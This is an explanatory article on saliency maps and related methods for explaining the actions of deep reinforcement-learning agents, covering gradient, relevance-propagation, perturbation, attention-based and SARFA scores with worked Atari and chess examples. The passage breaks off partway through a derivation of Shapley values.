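# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement-learning networks with saliency maps and generated states

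## What does a reinforcement-learning network compute, and what would explain one of its actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated road, a patient under treatment), receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such a network can beat an expert human at a video game, but it outputs only a number for each possible move, without showing why one move's number was the highest.

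Researchers use two families of methods to try to explain why an agent chose an action. The first produces saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the network's input that score how much each region affects the output. The second uses a generative model, a network that produces synthetic images, to find inputs that make the agent behave in a chosen way. Researchers ran most experiments with both families between 2017 and 2023, on small networks that play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console.

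### From screen to action

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, outputs an action, and gets a reward and the next observation. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In an Atari game, the observation is an image of the screen, the action is a joystick move or a button press, and the reward is the change in score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the problem up this way in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the deep Q-network.

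The game emulator keeps an internal state, but the agent receives only pixels, and several internal states can produce the same screen. For example, a still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave the network a stack of the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Strictly, the "state" is the underlying situation and the "observation" is what the network receives, though papers often use "state" for both.

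What the agent tries to maximise is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

A deep Q-network estimates the action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the future reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 256 units, and one output for each legal action, with between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. The agent plays by taking the action with the largest output, although during training it sometimes acts at random to explore. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the output for the action just taken closer to a target, $r + \gamma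 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step.

An actor-critic agent splits the work between two outputs. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced the version that many explanation studies use, A3C, in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actor gives one unbounded score per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

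$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0.69, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and so do logits of 5.69, 5 and 5. The critic outputs a single number, the state value $V(s)$, which estimates the future reward from the current state and doesn't depend on which action is being considered. The actor and critic usually share every layer except the last. Training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable when it turns out worse.

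### Advantage, with three actions

"Better than the critic's estimate" has an exact form. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage is what remains of an action value once the state value is gone:

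$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

For example, a network playing a racing game with a slower car just ahead might have three moves, with made-up action values of 6, 2 and 4. If its policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the state value is the weighted average 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.5.

| Action | Probability | Action value | Advantage |
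|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.50 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Hold straight | 0.25 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Steer right | 0.25 | 4 | −0.5 |

The advantages always average to zero when weighted by the same probabilities. Suppose the same car is ahead when the race is going much better, so that every action value is 10 points higher: 16, 12 and 14. The state value rises to 14.5, but the advantages don't change, so the case for steering left is as strong as before.

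If an agent always takes the best action, its state value equals its highest action value, here 6, so the advantages become 0, −4 and −2. The chosen action then has an advantage of zero in every situation, and only the gap to the other actions shows how much the choice matters. Wang and colleagues' network subtracts a plain average instead of the weighted one, which shifts all the advantages by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

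### Why an action is harder to explain than a label

The tools for explaining agents mostly come from image classification, and they fit agents imperfectly. A classifier maps an image to a label. An agent selects actions in sequence, and the effects of those actions can interact over long periods (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*). A move to the left, for example, may make sense only as preparation for a later shot. Someone can compare a dog classifier's heat map with the dog's location in the image, but nobody knows in advance where on the screen the reason for a left turn should be.

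The reason for an agent's action may not be on the screen at all. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that thousands of time steps can pass between an action and the reward it earns. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) conclude in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that an agent's decision is part of an overarching policy, and that the delayed reward that shaped it may leave no visible trace in the current frame. A saliency map cannot show that part of the reason.

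A saliency map of the current frame also leaves out any information the agent has stored from earlier frames. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) receive one frame at a time and carry information forward in a recurrent layer, which feeds its own earlier activity back into itself. Such an agent can use a ball's velocity even though no single frame contains it.

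A single Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, and the first can far outweigh the second. Huber and colleagues found that the Q-values of their Pac-Man agent were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. If covering a corner of the screen lowers all three action values in the racing example by 10, the network's output changes a lot, but the car still steers left. A method that scores the corner by the change in one Q-value will wrongly mark it as very important to the action. Wang and colleagues observe that in Enduro, an Atari racing game, the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is imminent. The rest of the time, the network is still estimating how well the race is going, so a map of its Q-values will still highlight parts of the screen. Actor-critic agents avoid this problem because they have separate outputs for the value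 of the situation and the choice of action, and Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate map for each.

### Atari as a test bed

Atari games suit this work partly because the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs the console's games for research, supplies dozens of them in one format, with frames of 210 by 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. One network design also works for many games. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and settings on seven games, beating all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. Wang and colleagues worked with 57 games. The games are also useful for studying explanations because a person can look at a frame of Breakout, name the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and form an opinion about which of them ought to matter.

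Most experiments on saliency maps for agents used these games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026). The evidence therefore mostly comes from small closed worlds with fixed rules and crisp graphics, and a result on Breakout may not carry over to a policy that takes a patient's blood pressure as input.

### Two questions to put to a network

When an agent playing Breakout moves the paddle left, a researcher can ask which parts of the frame mattered for that move, such as the ball, the paddle or a gap in the wall of bricks. To find out, the researcher either makes small changes to the frame, such as blurring or blacking out a patch, and measures how the output changes, or computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel. A saliency map displays the results.

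A researcher can also choose a behaviour and look for frames that would produce it, such as screens on which the network gives every action a low value or rates one action far above the rest. The researcher expresses the behaviour as a formula on the network's outputs, called a target function, and searches the images that a generative model can produce for those that score highest. The agent may never have seen any of these synthetic screens.

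Some methods combine the two. Like a saliency map, a counterfactual state starts from a real frame, but the frame is altered slightly so that the agent would take a different action. In Breakout, for example, the ball might be moved just far enough that the agent moves the paddle right.

A saliency map concerns one decision, so researchers call it a local explanation. A global explanation describes the whole policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, a 2026 paper on policies that choose treatments for sepsis, applies the same distinction outside games. For a global explanation, it removes one input feature from the network and measures, for example, how far the patients' probability of survival falls. For local explanations, it shuffles a feature's values and measures the effect in each state, which ranks the features for individual decisions. Generated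 states can fall between the two levels. A single synthetic screen is as local as a single saliency map, but a large collection begins to describe the policy, though only in the situations that the search reached.

### Looking right and being right

An explanation of either sort can be convincing but false. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Huber and colleagues say that the pixels a saliency map marks as most relevant should be those most relevant to the agent's strategy. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation makes sense to a person. A map of Breakout that highlights the ball is plausible, because a human player watches the ball. If the network relies on the position of its paddle instead, the map has no fidelity. A map that highlights the score display looks like a mistake but may be accurate.

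Testing whether an explanation is convincing differs from testing whether it is faithful to the network. Huber and colleagues warn that studies relying on human judgement alone may measure only how convincing the maps look. In 2020, Puri and colleagues recorded which pieces human experts considered important in a set of chess puzzles, and compared them with the pieces that saliency maps picked out for a chess program. Huber and colleagues point out that agreement there shows that the maps match human reasoning, but the program might have reached the same move by another route. A test of fidelity has to use the network itself. In the common procedure, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers remove the features or states that the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops, or remove the others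 and check whether it holds.

People want explanations of agents largely to predict what an agent will do in situations they have not watched. For that purpose, a plausible saliency map with low fidelity is worse than no map, because it gives them confidence in the wrong prediction. Plausibility is still useful, because an explanation only helps people who can follow it.

### Where the two families stand in the field

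Saulières's survey, which first appeared in 2025 and covers papers up to 2024, sorts the literature by what a method is meant to explain. It lists 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions. These counts can't be read as shares of the field, because some papers appear under several headings and others are included because their policies happen to be readable, though explanation was not the goal. The counts add up to 279, while Saulières places 238 papers directly within the field.

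Saliency maps are the largest group of methods for explaining single actions, with 32 works. Fifteen of these add an attention module to the network, which weights parts of the image during processing, and take the map from those weights. Ten alter the input and measure the effect, and seven use gradients. Generated states appear under other headings. Some are classed as counterfactual states, a group of five works, three of which use generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Others are classed as critical states, which are situations that strongly affect the agent's behaviour. That group has eight works, including the 2020 work of Rupprecht and colleagues. A much larger group of 88 works replaces or imitates the network with something a person can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program.

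Saulières acknowledges that the field has no agreed classification, and other surveys divide it differently. Cheng and colleagues use four levels: features of the input, states along a recorded run of play, the training data, and the model itself. Saliency maps belong to the first level, and generated states are closest to the second. Cheng and colleagues note that second-level methods that learn from recorded runs depend on the quality of the recordings and reveal little about states missing from them, a weakness that is relevant to generated states. They also list explaining the reinforcement learning now used to fine-tune language models as an open problem. *SPOTting the Future*, an August 2026 paper on explaining agents by looking ahead, uses the same four levels and still treats feature-level and state-level methods as useful for interpreting individual decisions after training.

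There are many of these methods, but it is much less clear how good they are relative to one another. Of the 238 papers, Saulières found 55 that compare their explanations with those of another method for explaining reinforcement learning, and also 55 that tested their explanations on people.

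## How does a saliency map trace an action to parts of the observation?

To draw a saliency map, a researcher first picks an output of the network to explain, such as the action value of steering left, the full set of logits, or the state value. Each method then scores the parts of the observation by their effect on that output, but the methods differ in how they do this.

### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked out the gradient method for image classifiers. They start from a model that needs no explaining, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that a pixel with a large weight matters more than one with a small weight. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves almost like one. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score $S$:

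$$S(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative. If the derivative is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Training a network already involves a backward pass, which computes derivatives layer by layer, starting from the output. Continuing that pass to the pixels gives the whole map at once, so the method is very fast.

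For an agent, the map uses one of the network's outputs in place of the class score. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) uses the value of the chosen action. Wang and colleagues drew one map for the part of their network that estimates the state value and another for the part that estimates advantages. In Enduro, the first map highlighted the road, the horizon and the score, while the second stayed almost blank until a car was immediately in front. Such maps are often called Jacobian saliency maps, because the Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

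Gradient maps of agents tend to look like scattered speckle. Li and colleagues show one for a frame of Ms. Pac-Man that marks a vague area of the maze without making clear which object there matters. According to Greydanus and colleagues, the problem is that following the gradient changes thousands of pixels by different small amounts, which usually produces an image the game could never show. Nothing in training makes the network respond smoothly to such images, so neighbouring pixels can have very different derivatives.

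A derivative also measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an output rises with the brightness of the ball up to 0.5 and stays flat above that. At full brightness the derivative is zero, so the map doesn't highlight the ball, even though erasing the ball would change the output a great deal.

Researchers have tried to clean up these maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the frame and averages their gradient maps. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues published in 2015, changes how the backward pass goes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. The deconvolutional network, an older visualisation method, instead passes a signal back only if the signal itself is positive, as Simonyan and colleagues show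 in comparing the two rules. Guided backpropagation requires both the input and the signal to be positive. The made-up numbers below show what each rule lets through.

| Input to the unit | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation discards every negative signal, which is the evidence that a feature lowers the output. The maps look cleaner, but their values are no longer derivatives of anything the network computes, so a researcher can't tell from a bright pixel what would happen if that pixel changed.

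### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output that the network actually produced. The output value, say an action value of 10, is the starting amount of relevance. The procedure splits it among the units in the layer below, then splits each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule:

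$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$, typically unit $i$'s activation times the weight of the connection. For each upper unit, the shares of its relevance passed down add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

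When some contributions are negative, there is more than one way to split a unit's relevance among the units below it. Suppose a unit has relevance 10 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three units below. For Atari games, Beylier and colleagues count only the positive contributions, which gives shares of 7.5, 2.5 and 0. For a simulated human arm, whose inputs can be negative, they double the positive shares and divide −10 among the negative contributions, which gives 15, 5 and −10. Both sets add up to 10, but the third unit is irrelevant under the first rule and strongly opposed to the output under the second. We can't tell from the network which rule is right.

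A black pixel has the value zero, so a rule that multiplies activations by weights would never give it any relevance. For the layer next to the pixels, Beylier and colleagues therefore use a separate rule that splits the relevance in proportion to the squares of the weights alone.

The researchers chose this method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than maps made by altering the frame. To turn the maps into numbers, they find the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output's relevance in each frame, trace each unit back to the pixels, and add up the relevance that falls on each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They average these sums over 50 frames to get a profile of the agent, which they can recompute at every stage of training. The "attention" in their title refers to these sums, not to attention layers.

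A profile is easier to test statistically than a set of heat maps. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main Atari results with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbations. But someone has to define the objects in advance, and the profile can show that the ball and the paddle both matter without showing that what matters is the distance between them.

### Blurring the frame

Greydanus and colleagues make a change that a person can see. They blur a small round area of the frame, run the network again, and measure how far its output moves. They call the current frame $I_t$ and a blurred copy of it $A(I_t)$. A mask $M(i,j)$, the same size as the frame, has values close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ that fade towards 0 with distance along a bell curve. The altered frame is

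$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0.9, the new pixel is 10% original and 90% blurred. Far from the centre the frame stays as it was. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the mask one of 5. If the centre lies on the ball in Pong, the ball smears into its surroundings and its exact position becomes uncertain.

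The score for that location compares the logits, written $\pi_u$, before and after:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

In words, the method takes the change in each action's logit, squares it, adds up the squares and halves the total. The sequence $I'_{1:t}$ contains all the frames so far, with only the latest one blurred, so the agent's memory of earlier frames is intact. The same procedure gives a map for the critic, using the state value:

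$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a region that raises the state value looks the same on the map as one that lowers it by the same amount.

In principle, the brightest region on a policy map can have no bearing on the action, because the score measures changes in logits rather than in action probabilities. In the racing example, logits of 0.69, 0 and 0 make the agent steer left half the time. If blurring the car ahead brings all three logits to zero, the agent becomes equally likely to choose each move, and the score is ½ × 0.69², or about 0.24. If blurring the horizon raises all three logits by 5, the action probabilities do not change, but the score is ½ × (25 + 25 + 25) = 37.5, more than 150 times as high. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. SARFA, a method that Puri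 and colleagues published in 2020, uses the probability of the chosen action instead.

The blur method is related to the gradient because the difference between the two outputs approximates a derivative in one direction, from the sharp frame to the blurred frame. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that this restriction makes their maps easier to read.

The method is much slower than computing a gradient. The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, so blurring around every pixel would take 6,400 extra runs of the network per frame. The method instead blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 extra runs, and enlarges the coarse grid of scores to fit the screen. The same runs also produce the critic's map, because the actor and critic share one network. A saliency video of a 2,000-frame episode still takes 512,000 extra runs.

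Blurring part of the current frame doesn't change what the agent has stored from earlier frames. To measure the influence of this memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the recurrent layer by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. This yields one number per time step rather than a map, because the memory's contents don't correspond to positions on the screen. They call the experiment preliminary, because when the policy responds strongly to a change in memory, it may be responding as it would to any disturbance at that moment.

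### Patches, random masks and whole objects

Huber and colleagues describe three general-purpose methods that work on the same principle. Occlusion sensitivity, the oldest, slides a square patch of one colour across the frame. The score of each position is how much the patch there lowers the action value of the move the agent originally chose.

RISE multiplies the frame by hundreds or thousands of random masks, each of which leaves some areas visible and darkens others. A pixel's score is the average action value over all the masked frames, weighted by how visible the pixel is in each one. Pixels that tend to be visible when the action value is high therefore get high scores.

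LIME divides the frame into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out many combinations of them and records the agent's output for each. It then fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are present, and uses each patch's weight in that model as its score.

RISE and LIME remove random combinations of parts of the screen, which helps when two parts carry the same information. Suppose an agent brakes if either of two warning lights is on, and both are on. A method that covers one place at a time gives both lights a score of zero, because the agent can still see the other light and brakes anyway. Some of the random combinations will cover both lights, which can reveal that they affect the decision to brake.

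Object saliency replaces pixels with things that a player would name. Iyer and colleagues published it in 2018, and Li and colleagues set out the same procedure. It needs a small hand-made picture of each kind of object, which a program slides across the frame to find matches. The program paints over each match with the background colour, giving an altered frame $s_o$, and records

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

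This method keeps the sign of the change in action value. If the action value of moving right is 20 with a ghost on the screen and 26 without it, the ghost scores −6. Li and colleagues call an object with a negative score "bad" and one with a positive score "good". As with any change in a single action value, a large score may reflect the agent's general prospects rather than its reason for moving right. Li and colleagues count two runs per object, but the unaltered frame only has to be run once, so ten objects take eleven runs.

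### Attention layers built into the agent

All the methods so far examine a finished agent. Some researchers instead train an agent with a layer that produces a map whenever it acts. Atrey and colleagues point to two examples from 2019, by Mott and colleagues and by Nikulin and colleagues. In a typical design, the earlier layers turn the frame into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers $v_i$. The attention layer gives every cell a weight $\alpha_i$, using softmax so that the weights add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum:

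$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The weights form a heat map without extra computation, but they don't measure how much each cell influenced the action, because that also depends on what the cell contains and what the later layers do with it. Suppose three cells have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the action depends on a feature whose values in those cells are 0, 5 and −2. Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of 0, 1 and −0.2, so the cell with the largest weight contributes nothing.

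The weights also have to add up to 1 on every frame, so on an empty stretch of road where no move is better than another, some cell will still get more weight than the rest, and the map will look as if the agent had found something. A bright cell may also carry information about an object beside it, because the convolutional layers have already mixed each cell with its neighbours. To find out whether a highly weighted cell matters, a researcher has to alter that part of the frame and watch the output (a perturbation test). Attention weights do show which cells the layer passed on. If a cell's weight is zero and the network has no route around the layer, the contents of that cell cannot have reached the action, although they may have helped to set the weights of the others.

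### Recent methods for agents

*Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2023) draws saliency maps for the purpose behind an action. It adds a third network, the Reasoner, to an actor-critic agent that plays Super Mario Bros. The Reasoner receives the difference between the frames before and after an action and sorts the action into one of four categories, by whether the gain was high or low and whether the screen changed a lot or a little. For example, an action with a low gain and a large change is classed as "prospect", a move that may lead to a gain later.

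Guo and colleagues report that maps tied to a purpose are more focused and easier to understand. It is less certain that these maps reflect the policy faithfully, because the purpose label comes from a separate network that uses the frame following the action. The policy did not have that frame when it chose the action.

Other recent work uses saliency during training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of an estimated value with respect to the observation, keeps only the highest-ranking pixels, and uses them to guide what the image-processing layers learn. For agents whose input is a list of measurements, *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses SHAP to score each measurement by its average effect over many combinations of the others. The scores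 then set how heavily each measurement counts in the learning algorithm. *ReShap* (2026) also attributes a policy's output to such measurements, on the grounds that the output depends on their joint contribution and not on any one alone.

### Access, cost and what "absent" means

A researcher's choice of method depends partly on how much of the agent they can inspect. Perturbation needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on an agent of any design, as long as the outputs include action values or logits and not just the chosen move. If the agent has a memory, the researcher must also restore that memory before each run.

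| Method | What the researcher needs | Work for one map | What replaces a removed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | The network's weights | One forward and one backward pass | Nothing is removed |
| Relevance propagation | Weights, activations and a rule for each layer | One forward and one backward pass | Nothing is removed |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | Logits or state value | 256 extra runs for an 80 × 80 frame | A blurred copy |
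| Occlusion | Action values | One run per patch position | A solid colour, often black or grey |
| RISE | Action values | One run per mask, often thousands | Black, fading at the edges |
| LIME | Action values and a way to divide up the frame | Often thousands of runs | Black |
| Object saliency | Action values and a picture of each object | One run per object, plus one | The background colour |
| Attention layer | An agent trained with the layer | None beyond normal play | Nothing is removed |

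Huber and colleagues timed the perturbation methods on a single graphics card. A map with blurred circles of radius 1 took about 23 seconds, one with radius 2 about 6 seconds, and one with radius 10 a third of a second, so finer detail takes longer. RISE with 3,000 masks took around 5 seconds. LIME took from about a second to more than half a minute, depending mainly on how it divided the frame. The finest settings are therefore too slow for live use, but fast enough for studying a few hundred recorded frames.

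The last column of the table matters more than the times. To measure what a ball contributes, a perturbation method has to replace the ball with something else. A grey square introduces its own edges and colour, and Greydanus and colleagues note that it might make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. Black is safer in most Atari games because their backgrounds are close to black. Blurring introduces little that is new, but it doesn't change areas of uniform colour, so an empty part of the screen scores zero even if the agent relies on it being empty. Painting over an object with the background colour can also produce a screen that never occurs in play, such as Breakout without a paddle, and the network's response to that screen may reveal little about how it responds to ordinary frames.

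Huber and colleagues conclude that each such map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one type of perturbation. They found this even for blurring, which researchers had adopted partly to avoid depending on a colour. They also point out that people often adjust the size and type of perturbation by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them with a computational test.

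The same problem arises when the input is a list of measurements. To remove a feature, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* sets all the weights leading out of it to zero, which has the same effect as feeding the network a zero for that feature. Depending on how the data are scaled, that zero could mean an average blood pressure or a blood pressure of zero. Shuffling the feature's values among patients avoids this by giving each patient another patient's real value, though that value may not fit the patient's other measurements.

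## How can a map explain the chosen action and not the value of the whole situation?

A map built from changes in action values can highlight something that played no part in the agent's choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example. White moves a bishop to the square b6 (written Bb6), where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop, and White's own queen plays no part in it. But White would be much worse off without that queen, so removing it lowers the value of every move, including Bb6. Object saliency, which records the drop in the chosen move's value, therefore marks the white queen as important, as does the state-value map of Greydanus and colleagues.

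A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it leaves Bb6 as good as before but makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. The policy map of Greydanus and colleagues highlights the pawn because it adds up the changes over all actions.

Puri and colleagues want a map with two properties, specificity and relevance. Specificity means a feature scores high only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the alternatives, which rules out the queen. Relevance means a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the values of other actions, which is meant to rule out the pawn. They named their method SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution.

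### How SARFA scores a feature

SARFA needs only the action values before and after a change to the observation, such as removing a chess piece or blurring a patch of an Atari frame. It first turns the values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls between the original state $s$ and the altered state $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

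If a change lowers all the action values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. This is how $\Delta p$ handles the queen example. This agent always plays the move with the highest value, so the shares only serve to compare values.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the others, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the remaining actions. It compares this distribution before and after the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

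$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

If the other actions keep their relative standing, $D$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. As they shift, $D$ grows and $K$ falls towards 0. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$, which lies close to the smaller of the two, so it is near zero if either one is near zero. Removing a chess piece can make some moves illegal, so SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

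### Three changes to the same state

Suppose an agent has three actions with values 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first. The table shows three possible changes. The last two columns give the older scores. One is the drop in the chosen action's value, as in object saliency. The other is half the sum of squared changes, the formula of Greydanus and colleagues applied to action values.

| Change | Values afterwards | Δp | K | SARFA | Drop in chosen value | Half the squared change |
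|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all values fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B: the chosen value falls by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 2 |
| C: the third value rises by 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 4.5 |

Change A is like removing the queen, and only SARFA gives it a score of zero. Change B lowers only the chosen action's value, and SARFA gives it the highest score of the three. The squared change gives its highest score to C, which doesn't affect the chosen action's value.

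Change C is like removing the pawn on c6, and here SARFA does less than Puri and colleagues claim. They write that the relevance term removes such features, and that the score should be low whenever $D$ is high, however large $\Delta p$ is. In the example the score only falls to 0.48, about three quarters of the score for B, because $\Delta p$ also depends on the other actions. When the third action improves, the first action's share shrinks even though its value has not changed. Improving the third action further raises the score towards 0.52, because $\Delta p$ keeps growing while $D$ can't rise above 1.31. The score drops further when the improved action started with a tiny share, as a move often does in chess, where there may be dozens of moves. If the third action had started with 1% of the remaining probability instead of 27%, and ended up with nearly all of it, a $\Delta p$ of 0.42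 would give a score of about 0.25.

It is also debatable whether such a feature should disappear from the map. After change C the agent would take the third action, because its value of 3 is now the highest, so the feature was part of the reason the agent took the first action and not the third. The pawn would matter to someone who asks why White played Bb6 and not Bb4, but not to someone who asks what makes Bb6 work.

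The scores also depend on the units of reward. Suppose the better of two moves is worth one pawn more than the other, and removing a piece halves that lead. With values in pawns, the better move's share falls from 73% to 62%. With values in hundredths of a pawn, a common unit in chess programs, the lead falls from 100 to 50 and the share stays at practically 100%, so the piece scores zero.

For implementing SARFA, the formula in the original paper is safer than the one in the appendix of Huber and colleagues, which gives $K$ as the divergence itself, without the step $1/(1+D)$. This is probably a misprint, but it would reverse the effect of the relevance term, so change B would score 0 and change C about 0.56.

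### Do the maps pick the pieces that experts pick?

Besides a study with chess players, Puri and colleagues ran an automated test on 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts with Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The test checks whether a saliency method scores these pieces higher than the rest.

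The result is a ROC curve. For every cut-off score, it plots the share of expert-marked pieces that score above it against the share of unmarked pieces that do. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, and its curve was better than the two older methods' curves. The harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$ also did better than either alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. When Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked, the area stayed at 0.92.

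As Huber and colleagues object, none of this measures fidelity. A program that had learned which pieces experts tend to mark could score just as well without ever consulting the chess engine. The test does provide some information about the engine, because when a puzzle has only one correct move, an accurate engine's values have to depend on the pieces that make that move work. It provides much less about positions where an engine and a master might prefer the same move for different reasons, which is where an explanation would be most useful. The engine was also Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves, and not a network trained by reinforcement learning. In Huber and colleagues' later fidelity tests on Atari agents, SARFA was the best method for action values, but only with a suitable type of perturbation.

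Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't show the importance of an empty square, because it only removes pieces, and that some of the altered positions are impossible. They also note that SARFA scores each feature separately, without accounting for how features interact.

### Averaging over every combination

Scoring features separately gives zero to both warning lights in the earlier example of the agent that brakes if either is on. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, solve this by considering every combination of features. The method starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever light is revealed first raises the probability of braking from 0 to 1, and the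 other adds nothing, so each light gets ½.

For a set $F$ of $n$ features, where $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

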